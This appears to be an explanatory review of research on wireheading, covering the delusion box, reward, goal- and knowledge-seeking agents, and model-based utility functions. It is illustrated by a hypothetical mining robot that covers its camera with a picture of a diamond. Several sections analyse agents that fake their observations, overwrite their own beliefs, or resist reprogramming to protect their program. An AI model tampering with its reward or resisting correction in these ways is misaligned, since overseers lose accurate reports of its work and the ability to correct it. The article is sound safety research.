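# Goals over computational facts versus sensory reward as protection against wireheading

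## Wireheading and what an agent's goal can be about

Wireheading is a failure in which an agent gains reward by interfering with the signal or process that measures its success, without achieving what the designer wanted to measure. AI researchers study it mainly in reinforcement learning, where a designer expresses a task as a numerical reward and builds an agent to maximize the total. The reward has to reach the agent through some physical channel, and a capable agent may find it easier to tamper with that channel than to do the task.

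Some proposed remedies for wireheading define the agent's goal over something other than the incoming signal, such as the state of the world as the agent models it or, most abstractly, the computations that the universe runs. An agent with such a goal would seem to gain nothing from a faked reading, but whether this is true depends on the details of the goal and on what else would satisfy it.

### Agents, histories and rewards

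The standard model splits the world into an agent and an environment, which take turns. At each time step the agent sends an action (such as starting the drill) and the environment sends back an observation (such as a camera image). The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, written h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012). A utility function u gives every possible history a number between 0 and 1, which the agent tries to make large. Some papers use an equivalent formulation with a loss, which the agent tries to make small.

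A reward is a utility that the agent receives from outside. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, treat each of a reinforcement-learning agent's observations as a pair consisting of information about the world and a reward between 0 and 1. The utility of a history is then the latest reward in it.

Such an agent chooses by looking ahead. The value of taking action a after history h is

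v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao),

where ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent gives to observation o coming next, and v(hao) is the value of the longer history that would result. That value in turn is the utility of the longer history, weighted by how much the agent counts utility at that distance in time, plus the value of the best action available from there. The agent works out v for each action and takes the one with the highest value.

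The early papers on wireheading build on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward maximizer. AIXI starts out ignorant of its environment, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. It discards the programs that contradict its history and gives each of the rest a weight that halves with every additional bit of program length. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal in this sense and that no computer could run it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare an agent of this type to a person playing a video game, who interacts with the game only through the screen and controller, and whose brain is not part of the game. An agent modelled as separate from its environment, and in contact with it only through actions and observations, is usually called a Cartesian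 agent.

The separation does not protect the reward. In this model, the environment produces the agent's observations, including its rewards, so the camera lens and the cable behind it are part of the environment, and the agent's actions can affect them. Ring and Orseau use the term "delusion box" for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

### Where the word comes from

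The idea goes back to experiments on rats. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, tried to put an electrode into a region of a rat's brain that controls sleep, but he missed. Thompson (1999) recounts in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, that the rat kept going back to the place where Olds had last switched on the current. Olds and Milner (1954) reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*.

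In an account that Thompson reprints, Olds describes withholding food from a rat for 24 hours and then placing it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. Halfway down the right arm, the rat would receive the current. It learned to go to that point and stopped there every time, without going on to the food.

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reports later measurements of how strong the pull was. When the pedal delivered no current, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, largely because it was under the only opening they could look out of, and about five times an hour or less after that. When it delivered current, they pressed it 200 or more times an hour, and the rate reached 7,000 with the electrode in the most effective spot. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified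 grid to get the current, even at shock levels that stopped hungry rats from running for food. The effect varied with the site, though, and animals with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down considerably in long sessions.

Olds's results suggested that the current excites cells that normally carry the effects of food and sex. The rats are a useful model for machines because the current set off the brain's measure of a good outcome without the outcome itself. The word "wirehead" came later, from a 1969 novella by Larry Niven, where it refers to people addicted to such a current.

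A reward maximizer that takes an action to raise the number it receives is almost exactly like the rat that presses a bar to raise its reward. But as Hibbard (2013) points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, an agent with some other kind of goal has no reward signal to raise, so "wireheading" needs a broader definition before it can apply to such an agent. Hibbard suggests using the delusion box as the test. An agent then counts as wireheading if it falsifies its own observations to do better by its own goal, whether or not any of those observations is a reward.

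### A bad measure and a broken one

Many agents collect reward for the wrong thing without tampering with how it is measured. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) gives the well-known case of an AI that was supposed to play a boat race but learned to circle one spot, repeatedly picking up a stray reward and never reaching the finish. The game calculated the score correctly under its rules, but the designers had picked the wrong thing to count.

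*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) also distinguishes wireheading from reward misspecification. A misspecified reward function correctly measures what it was built to measure, but that quantity is a poor stand-in for the designer's aim. A wireheading agent interferes with how the reward is computed or observed. Misspecification therefore calls for a better specification, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it. Majha and colleagues point out that an agent with a perfectly specified reward function may still corrupt the observations that function uses.

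The terminology is not settled. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* counts wireheading as one kind of "reward hacking", a broad term for exploiting flaws in a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering", which excludes merely gaming a reward function, and applies "wireheading" only to tampering with the reward function's code or output. It treats faking the function's inputs as a separate problem. A broader sense of "wireheading" that also includes faking inputs is more useful for comparing goals, because an agent with no reward function to edit can still have inputs to fake.

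Majha and colleagues also conjecture that misspecification and wireheading are the only ways an agent's goals can differ from its designer's. This looks too strong, since it omits a case that Everitt and colleagues set aside, in which training produces a model that is itself an optimizer and may have its own objective.

### The mining robot

In an invented example, a mining robot has a camera pointed at its collection tray. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 otherwise, and it has time for one action. It can dig, which yields a diamond with probability 0.6, or cover the camera with a picture of a diamond, which yields no diamond but always earns a reward of 1.

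| Action | Expected diamonds | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dig | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

A reward maximizer covers the camera because doing so gives it a reward of 1 instead of 0.6. This is not a mistake, since reward is all it maximizes.

The obvious adjustments do not change the result. If the designer raises the reward for a diamond from 1 to 10, the picture earns 10 too, while digging earns an expected 6. A better drill narrows the gap, but digging matches the picture only if it never fails. Doubt about the trick helps somewhat. With a reward of 1, if the robot gives the picture a probability p of fooling the camera, covering the lens earns an expected p, and the robot digs as long as p is below 0.6. That protection wears off as the robot learns how its camera works. A penalty for covering the lens would work if it were larger than 0.4,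 but it requires a detector, which the robot could also interfere with.

Simulated agents wirehead, as the arithmetic implies, at least when they plan well enough. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017), a browser demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a grid world with a tile where an agent can alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by playing normally. Majha and colleagues reran this demonstration and added three variants, in which the tile corrupts the reward function, the observations, or the process that generates the observations. Agents with little computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, but agents with a long enough planning horizon used it consistently.

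One could object that the mining robot is a case of misspecification rather than wireheading, since its designer asked for a camera image of a diamond and got one. The objection has some force, because the classification depends on whether the camera is part of the measurement or part of the thing measured. If the designer was using the camera to find out about diamonds, then covering it is wireheading, because it breaks the measuring instrument. The objection also suggests a remedy, which is to stop defining the goal in terms of images.

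### Four things a goal can refer to

The literature offers four main candidates for what to define a goal on.

- **Observations.** Utility depends on what comes in through the sensors, so the robot succeeds when its camera shows a diamond.
- **States of a learned world model.** The agent infers from its history what state the world is in and computes utility from that state, as Hibbard proposed in 2012, so the robot succeeds when its model of the world contains a diamond.
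- **Outcomes as scored by the present reward function.** The agent predicts where each course of action leads and grades the whole prediction with the reward function it has now, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, so the robot gains nothing by installing a more generous function for later.
- **Facts about which computations run.** The loss of a physicalist agent, the kind that Kosoy and Appel (2021) describe in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output, so the robot's designer would have to describe success in those terms.

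### Two questions for every design

The first question is whether the agent gains by falsifying its inputs. It does if, scored by its own goal, faking them has a higher expected value than acting honestly. The reward-maximizing robot gains, because faking has an expected value of 1 and acting honestly has 0.6.

This question is about incentives, which are an imperfect guide to what a trained system does. The weaker planners of Majha and colleagues passed up a trick that would have benefited them. Agents can also use a trick when another course would be better. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on two tasks in which they could relieve a need-like reward signal directly. The total return from this relief was capped, and solving the task was optimal in every setting the experimenters checked. The agents still relieved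 the signal and left the task unsolved until the experimenters added a modest penalty for doing so. A goal that removes the incentive to wirehead is worth having, but it does not guarantee how an agent will behave after training.

Even if an agent gains nothing by falsifying its inputs, its goal may still permit an easy substitute for the intended result. For the mining robot, a substitute is any action that scores above 0.6 by the robot's own goal and produces no diamond. If the robot's goal is about its world model, covering the camera with the picture gains it nothing, because it knows that it hung the picture itself and so the picture gives it no reason to believe there is a diamond. But the model is stored in memory. Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning agent that receives more reward the more order it believes there is, and that can inspect and change its own memory while running.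 It could find where the belief is stored and replace it with whichever belief yields the most reward, without altering any camera images or cleaning the room.

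## 2011: The delusion box and four kinds of agent

In 2011 Ring and Orseau asked which agents would falsify their own observations if they could. They compared four agents: one that maximizes reward, one that pursues a goal, one that predicts its inputs, and one that gathers knowledge. They argued that only the knowledge-gathering agent would leave its observations mostly alone. They call their claims "statements" and support them with "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Some arguments are close to proofs, while others rest on special cases.

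### The model

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world proper, which for the mining robot includes the rock, the tray and any diamond in it. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. At each step the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

o = d(a, oᵉ),

where a is the agent's action and d is the function that the box computes. The action has two parts, a = ⟨d, aᵉ⟩. One is a program for the box to run, and the other is an ordinary action, such as digging, for the inner environment. The box starts with a program that passes every observation through unchanged, and the agent can replace that program at any step.

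This is a cleaner test than a picture hung over a camera, because setting the box does not use up a turn. The agent can dig and falsify the result in the same step, so if it stops digging, that is because digging no longer raises its score. The inner environment also cannot access the box's program, so nothing in the world can react to it.

All four agents choose actions by looking ahead as described earlier, with the value of a history given by

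v(h) = w(t, n) · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha),

where t is the present step, n is the step at which h ends, and the horizon function w sets how much utility at step n counts from the standpoint of step t. The agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility u(h) | Weight w(t, n) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 up to m steps ahead, then 0 |
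| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | 2ᵗ⁻ⁿ, which halves with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted its input, otherwise 0 | 1 up to m steps ahead, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 at exactly m steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

The last utility needs some explanation. Like AIXI, the agent discards the programs that contradict its history, and ρ(h) is the total prior weight of those that still fit. The knowledge-seeking agent therefore scores higher the more candidates it has ruled out. (Ring and Orseau define utilities as lying between 0 and 1, which −ρ(h) does not, but adding 1 to it would fix this without changing any choice.)

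For each agent, they also define an informed variant, which already knows its true environment. They expect the learning agents to approach the behavior of the informed ones over time but do not prove this.

### When a reward maximizer uses the box

Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Let P(DB) be the probability the agent gives to the environment containing a delusion box, and let r̄ be the reward it expects if it does not use the box.

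If the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1, it gets 1 when the box exists and at least 0 when it does not, so this course is worth at least P(DB). If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r̄ when the box exists and at most 1 when it does not, so this course is worth at most P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)). Using the box is certainly better when

P(DB) > P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB),

which rearranges to P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1, or

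P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The mining robot expects 0.6 from digging, so the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. Once the robot is more than 71% sure that it can control its own camera image, it will do so.

This threshold is an upper limit, because the derivation assumes the worst case for using the box and the best case for leaving it alone. If digging gives the same reward whether or not the trick works, and a failed trick gives none, the robot switches at a lower threshold, the 0.6 found earlier. In general, the threshold under these assumptions is r̄. It never exceeds Ring and Orseau's, since 1/(2 − r̄) ≥ r̄ is equivalent to (1 − r̄)² ≥ 0. The gap is widest for agents that expect little reward without the box. For an agent that expects only 0.1, the upper limit is 0.53, but under the simpler assumptions it would try the box at any probability above 0.1.

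The argument applies only to an agent that already considers the delusion box probable enough. Ring and Orseau say in a footnote that the agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, and they assume that exploration has raised P(DB) as high as the argument needs. That is a substantial assumption for an agent modelled on AIXI, which explores too little to overcome the bias of its initial beliefs, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. *AIXIjs* includes a theorem that, for any computable policy, some choice of initial weights makes AIXI stick to that policy for as long as it expects more than a set amount of reward from it. A mining robot with unlucky weights could therefore dig forever without learning how its camera works.

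Nobody would want to rely on that, though, since it protects the reward only by making the agent bad at learning. Later theorists have mostly accepted the conclusion. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper that proposes a safer relative of AIXI, assumes that AIXI ends up hijacking its reward and cites Ring and Orseau.

### Why a goal about observations does no better

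The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but Statement 2 is that it will use the box too. Suppose that the shortest string of observations that would meet the goal has length s, and that the agent needs l steps to bring about such observations honestly, where l is at least s. Because utility halves with each step of delay, programming the box to produce the string is worth at least P(DB) · 2⁻ˢ, while honest work is worth at most 2⁻ˡ. The agent uses the box once

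P(DB) > 2ˢ⁻ˡ.

If a single image of a full tray meets the goal, and filling the tray takes 11 steps, the threshold is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. It is this low largely because the discount is steep, and a more patient agent would have a higher threshold. Still, the incentive to cheat grows with the length of the honest task, which is worrying.

Delay makes no difference for the one-step mining robot. If its goal is to see an image of a diamond, covering the camera succeeds with probability P(DB) and digging with probability 0.6, the same as when the image earned a reward. Moving the test for success from the reward channel into the agent's utility function doesn't help, because the function still depends only on observations, and the box can output any observations that digging could produce. The robot could also use the box to fake the results of a more demanding test, such as one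 that required images from three angles and a reading from a scale.

This reasoning requires a utility function that does not depend on the agent's actions. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), from the same conference, Daniel Dewey also criticized reward maximization, and considered agents whose utility is a function of the whole history, including actions. He called them observation-utility maximizers and showed that every agent can take this form. For any agent, assigning utility 1 to histories in which each action is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 to all others, gives a utility function whose maximization reproduces the agent's behavior. No theorem could therefore show that all agents with utility functions over histories use the box, since some of them behave exactly like agents that do not.

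The mining robot could, for instance, have a utility of 1 for any history in which it saw a diamond and never covered its camera. Covering the camera would then be worth 0 and digging 0.6. But the designer has to identify every action that amounts to covering the camera. In Ring and Orseau's model, the program for the box is part of the action, and the designer would need a good account of how the robot's sensors work to pick out the deceptive programs. Hibbard's proposal of the following year relies on the agent's learned model for that account.

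Dewey's main proposal was an agent that is uncertain about its utility function. *Value learners & wireheading*, a later forum post, summarizes the design: the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, which it updates on its history, and it rates each possible future by the distribution it would have if that future came about. Whether such an agent gains by faking its inputs depends on the updating rule, which here too the designer has to get right in advance. Suppose the mining robot treats its operator's spoken approval as evidence about which utility function is right. If the rule uses only the sound, the robot could change its apparent goal by playing a recording, whereas a rule that also takes the robot's actions into account could give the recording no weight.

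### Prediction and knowledge

Statement 3 concerns the prediction-seeking agent. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the weight on the environments still consistent with the agent's history, so an agent in an environment with prior weight ρ(q) makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it predicts well. A prior weight of 1/1024 means about ten errors. A complicated world has a long program and therefore a tiny weight, so the agent makes many errors while learning it. But the set of all environments that contain a delusion box has more total weight than any one of its members, so the agent needs fewer errors to become convinced that the box exists than to learn the rest of the world. Once it gives the box a probability above one half, it programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless string of zeros, and makes no more errors.

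The reward maximizer can use the box to overwrite only its reward and still see everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau think this blindness makes those two agents more like human drug users than the reward maximizer is.

For the knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, the argument is that it would not use the delusion box. The intuition, as Orseau explained in the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), is that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would be introducing.

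Suppose the agent has ruled out every environment without a box, and the remaining weight of 1/2 is spread evenly over eight environments, which differ in whether each of three rocks contains a diamond. If the agent sets the box to output zeros, it would see zeros in all eight environments, so it can't rule any of them out and the remaining weight stays at 1/2 however long it watches. If it leaves the box alone and cracks the rocks open, each rock rules out half of the remaining environments, and the weight falls to 1/4, 1/8 and finally 1/16. Its utility is then −1/16 instead of −1/2.

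Statement 4 is only that the informed variant, which already knows the true environment, will not use the box *consistently*. It allows occasional use, for example to find out whether there is a box at all.

With this kind of goal, the mining robot is indifferent to diamonds. If the 0.6 reflects its ignorance about where the diamond lies, then digging leaves it with an expected 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 of the weight it started with, while hanging up a picture whose effect it can foresee leaves all of it. The robot therefore digs. But a seam that certainly held a diamond would also leave all of the weight, and a seam with even odds would leave half, so the robot would choose the even odds over the certain diamond. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This design seems a poor choice for anyone with a task to assign, since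 it removes the incentive to fake results by making the agent stop aiming for the result the designer wanted.

### The problem of noise

Orseau later proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) that, for a class of horizon functions, the learning agent eventually performs as well as the informed one. This filled a gap in Statement 4, where Ring and Orseau had only expected the result to hold. But the work also exposed another gap, because the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, as Orseau told Muehlhauser. In a random environment, it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, which Orseau conceded one could well regard as self-delusion.

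This happens because an observation can be improbable for two reasons. The agent may not know which environment it is in, or the environment may be random. Either one lowers ρ(h), which in a random world is the probability the agent gave to the history. If a television shows one of 1,000 equally likely patterns every second, each pattern divides ρ(h) by 1,000. Watching the television therefore lowers ρ(h) more than examining any rock in the mine would, even though the agent learns nothing from the patterns.

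The same flaw undermines Statement 4. If the delusion box had a source of randomness, the 2011 agent would score best by programming the box to output static. An agent with limited computing power might not need real randomness, because it could write a program whose output it could not predict. Ring and Orseau avoid this second possibility by not requiring their agents to be computable.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired the design by changing the utility function. The new agent, KL-KSA, scores the drop in its own uncertainty about which environment it is in:

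u = Ent(w) − Ent(w | o), where Ent(w) = −Σ w(ν) log w(ν).

Here w(ν) is the weight that the agent gives to environment ν. When the agent receives an observation o, it multiplies each weight by ν(o)/ξ(o), the probability that ν gave to o divided by the weighted average of all the environments' probabilities. If every environment gives the television's static the same probability, each ratio is 1, the weights don't change, and the utility is 0. The calculation is the same for a string that the agent wrote into the box, once it is sure that the box exists. The argument behind Statement 4 therefore also applies to random worlds with the new utility. Orseau and colleagues also showed that the agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, and that it avoids traps it could not escape. An agent that only wanted to predict its future could also cheat by jumping into a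 trap where every observation is the same.

Simulations agree with the theory. *AIXIjs* tested agents in a grid world with a source of random observations next to the starting point. Two agents of the 2011 type stayed to watch the noise, while KL-KSA explored normally. In a second test, each agent had 200 steps to explore a 10 × 10 grid whose only randomness came from a dispenser of rewards. KL-KSA visited about 99% of the reachable squares on average, while the other two visited 87% and 73%.

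However, the 99% depended on the agent's model of the grid. When the agents knew everything except the dispenser's location, KL-KSA averaged 77%, because once it found the dispenser it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. The knowledge-seeking agent is interested only in the parts of its environment that its model leaves uncertain, although Ring and Orseau describe it as interested in every part.

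*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, gives an example in which the older type of agent may fail to seek knowledge even without noise, in environments that can stop producing observations. Leike and Hutter showed that, with a finite horizon, a computer can approximate both types in the weak sense that a procedure eventually settles on nearly optimal actions, although nobody can tell when it has done so.

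A designer who wants both exploration and useful work could combine the two goals. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed, normally maximizes reward as AIXI does, but switches to knowledge-seeking for a while whenever it expects to learn enough. This fixes AIXI's lack of exploration, but it does not help against wireheading and probably makes it worse. While exploring, the agent would learn about the delusion box, and it would then use the box when it returned to maximizing reward.

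### Agents that the environment can rewrite

So far the agents have had nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau then remove this protection by placing the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever program it finds there. The agent's action now has a third part, a proposed next version of its own program, and each observation o = ⟨o″, c⟩ includes the program c that the agent will actually have from then on. The value of an action becomes

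v(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, n) · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))],

where h′ is the longer history hao and n is the step at which it ends. The important change is in the last term. An agent with a fixed program could assume that it would take the best available action at the next step. This agent has to assume that it will do whatever its next program c chooses, so it has a reason to protect a program that chooses well.

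For comparison, Ring and Orseau introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise. Statement 5 is that this agent will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, one action is harmless and another deletes the agent's program for a single step before restoring it. Once the agent gives this possibility enough weight, it never takes the second action again. If that action later becomes harmless, the agent will not find out.

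Statement 6 is that a reward maximizer with a delusion box can be equivalent to the survival agent. The argument relies on special conditions:

- The agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action, never changes its program again, and sets the box to output 0.
- The agent can falsify its reward without losing any information from the inner environment, including the true reward.
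- The agent is the informed variant, so it already knows its environment.

Under these conditions the optimal reward maximizer sets the box to output 1 at every step. If the environment turns it into the simpleton, it receives 0 from then on, so it receives 1 exactly when it still has its original program. The two agents therefore have the same utility, and since they also have the same horizon, they behave the same way. A mining robot in this position would have no further use for diamonds, but it would have a strong reason to prevent anyone from reprogramming it.

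Ring and Orseau suggest that the result holds more generally, under what they call reasonable circumstances. That seems roughly right, but the exact equivalence would fail if a third possible program, different from the original, also kept the box set to 1. The reward maximizer would lose no reward by becoming that program, while the survival agent would count the change as a failure. The reward maximizer has reason to protect its own program only as a means of keeping the falsified rewards coming.

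It might even give up its program for a large enough reward. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a related thought experiment in which an agent is promised more reward than it could get any other way if it becomes a simpleton. A reward maximizer that trusts the offer accepts it. If the offer is false, the agent is left with very little reward and no way to recover.

The other agents fit the survival pattern less well. The goal-seeking agent has to blind itself to use the box, but it may need to see the world to stay safe. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue its goal honestly or to look first for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar conflict, because it cannot watch for danger without making prediction errors.

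According to Statement 7, the knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. The argument is about a close relative of this agent that scores 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. That agent has to keep its program intact, because a simpleton that receives only predictable zeros is never surprised. But an intact program does not guarantee surprises, so the agent also has to keep exploring the world outside the box, at some risk to itself.

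## 2011 to 2016: Goals computed from a learned model of the world

The reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents of 2011 use the delusion box because their utility depends only on what they observe. In September 2011, Hibbard submitted *Model-based Utility Functions*, which proposes that an agent should first work out what the world is like and then compute utility from that. He compares this to how he cares about his dogs. Because he can't see or hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from that belief. A film on television doesn't change this belief, because he knows that films are make-believe.

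Having a model of the world is not enough to protect an agent against wireheading. Brian Tomasik distinguishes rewards based on beliefs about the world from ordinary model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent builds a model only to get better at collecting a simple reward. AIXI, for example, models its environment as thoroughly as any agent could, but it still maximizes reward.

### Inferring a model, then scoring it

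The agent begins by choosing a program to serve as its model. Hibbard lets the candidate programs include random steps, so each one gives the history h a probability P(h | q) instead of simply fitting it or not. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 at every step, for example, gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The agent picks the program

λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) · ρ(q),

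where ρ(q) is a prior weight that favors shorter programs, as in AIXI.

The chosen program q has internal states, such as whether the collection tray contains a diamond. The history usually leaves some doubt about them, so the agent takes an average:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z).

Here z is one possible sequence of internal states, P(z | h, q) is its probability given the history, and u(h, z) is the utility the agent would assign if it were sure of z.

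The history includes actions, so the agent can account for what it has done to its own sensors. The designer doesn't need to list the deceptive actions, because the agent learns which ones break the link between the tray and the image.

The agent starts without a model from which to compute utility. It therefore trains first with a different utility function, which makes it explore, and switches to its real one later. Hibbard develops the proposal in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), where he suggests using Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking function during the training period.

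### Two worked examples

Hibbard's main example is a world with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r copies the previous value of s, v copies the previous value of r, and s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true. There is a 1% chance at each step that s takes the opposite value instead. The agent has two sensors, which show s and v. It also has a delusion box, which lets it override both sensors and choose the readings itself. At each step the agent names a value for r, which it cannot see, and its utility is 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong.

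The agent has to discover that r exists. The sensor readings normally repeat every seven steps, and two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to produce such a cycle. When the agent overrides the sensors for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the step it would have reached anyway, so something other than the readings must store its position. Hibbard searched 1,458 combinations of the simplest possible rules and starting values, and only the true rules fit. He argues that the agent will very probably learn them, though he does not quite prove it, since a run of coincidences could mislead the agent.

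Given the right model, he does prove that the agent never overrides its sensors. An agent that blinds itself has to guess r from old readings, and the guesses get worse at every step because of the random reversals. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* puts its accuracy at 0.99 with working sensors and 0.5 without them. (The first figure looks slightly too low. Since r copies the value of s that the agent saw one step earlier, an agent with working sensors should always be right, and 0.99 is its accuracy after a single blind step. The conclusion is the same.)

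In Hibbard's other example, the agent's goal is to predict the next value of a variable that its sensor does show. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so its average accuracy is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it overrides the sensor permanently, its accuracy is 0.5. The agent learns that the variable is distinct from the sensor reading by overriding the sensor for a step or two and finding the old value still there afterwards. In this world, an agent that never tampered with its sensor would have no evidence for the distinction.

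The examples are all limited in that the agent can only guess at the hidden variables and cannot change them, so it obviously needs good information. Hibbard generalizes from this that agents with model-based utility won't delude themselves, because they need accurate estimates and so must keep observing. He allows for an exception in a deterministic world, where an agent that has learned the model no longer needs to observe. He acknowledges that he is arguing from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents.

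### The mining robot with a model

Suppose the mining robot's utility is the probability, according to its model, that a diamond is in the tray, and that the model is right about digging and cameras. The table includes a third option, in which the robot digs and covers the camera in the same turn, as Ring and Orseau's delusion box would allow.

| Action | Chance that the camera shows a diamond | What the robot then believes | Expected utility |
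|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | 0.6 | There is a diamond if it sees one, and none otherwise | 0.6 |
| Cover the camera | 1 | There is no diamond | 0 |
| Dig and cover the camera | 1 | There is a diamond with probability 0.6 | 0.6 |

Covering the camera instead of digging no longer pays, because the robot knows that the picture is its own.

The third row shows that the robot is protected even when it doesn't need information, because a fake camera image has no value to it. With only one turn, it has no use for the image, so it neither gains nor loses by faking it. A second turn would give it a reason to look. Suppose the robot could then dig at another seam, with the same chance of success, but would have to empty the tray first. If it can see the tray, it keeps a diamond if it has found one and digs again if it hasn't, so it succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. If it has covered the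 camera, it has to decide blindly, and its chance is 0.6 whatever it does. This lower chance of success is an extra deterrent, and its size depends on the task.

### Finding the diamond in the model

All of this assumes that the robot's utility function refers to the contents of the tray. But the designer has to write that function before the robot has learned a model, so there is not yet a variable for the tray that the function can refer to. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, a description that the agent later matches to a structure in its model. For a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy, the specification might include Smith's name, address and photograph, and an account of what health is.

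This requires some prior knowledge of the environment. A designer who knows the environment completely, as in chess, can program the model in advance and skip the matching, while one who knows nothing about it cannot write a specification. Hibbard thinks that designers of agents in the physical world fall in between, since they can safely assume that the world contains things like people, buildings and businesses.

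If the agent finds nothing that fits the specification, it fails or keeps exploring. If it finds several things that fit, it may choose the wrong one, which can lead to wireheading. The mining robot's model has one variable for the tray and another for the camera image. If the specification is a set of photographs of diamonds, the image may be the better match, in which case the robot covers the camera, as the reward maximizer does.

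Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist and does not discuss how they would work. In *Half-baked idea*, an informal forum post on how to make an AI care about the animals in a room instead of their images, the poster considers having it search for a world model whose objects move as the animals do. However, the search may settle on the pixels of the camera's screen. When a commenter recommended Hibbard's paper, the poster asked whether its section on specifications ignored the main problem. The question is a little harsh, since Hibbard states the assumption plainly, but most of the difficulty does seem to lie in the matching step.

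An agent could also learn the match from examples. In the forum post *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski imagines teaching a system to build bridges. People label situations as successes or failures, and the system learns a classifier that takes states of its world model, rather than its observations, as input. If the system later thinks of a new way to fool its camera, it should reject the idea because no bridge would result. If its model of physics changes, it can relearn the classifier from the same examples.

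Demski objects that a wrong hypothesis will always fit the examples at least as well as the right one. The system could conclude that a success is any situation that people label as a success. No further example can count against this, because people would have to label that example too. Demski suggests asking people to judge made-up cases, including imaginary worlds in which nobody labels anything. People could do this only if the system explained its model in terms they understood, which is itself a hard problem. Researchers now study a version of this problem as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A model trained to predict camera images may contain the information that someone has tampered with the camera, and researchers want to train it to report this.

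### False evidence and mistaken models

The robot learns its model from observations that it can falsify, so it might give itself false evidence until the model contained a diamond.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes explicit why the robot would not plan to do this. Its utility function, u(hₘ, h), has two arguments. The agent learns its model from hₘ, its actual history up to now, and uses that model to score every possible future h. Under the robot's present model, the tray is empty in a future where the robot feeds itself false evidence. Similarly, the present model of the cleaning agent that could overwrite its own beliefs predicts that the room would stay dirty if it did so. Hibbard's 2013 note gives the human analogy that he does not take up methamphetamine because he expects addiction would stop him caring about his health and family, and he judges that future by what he cares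 about now.

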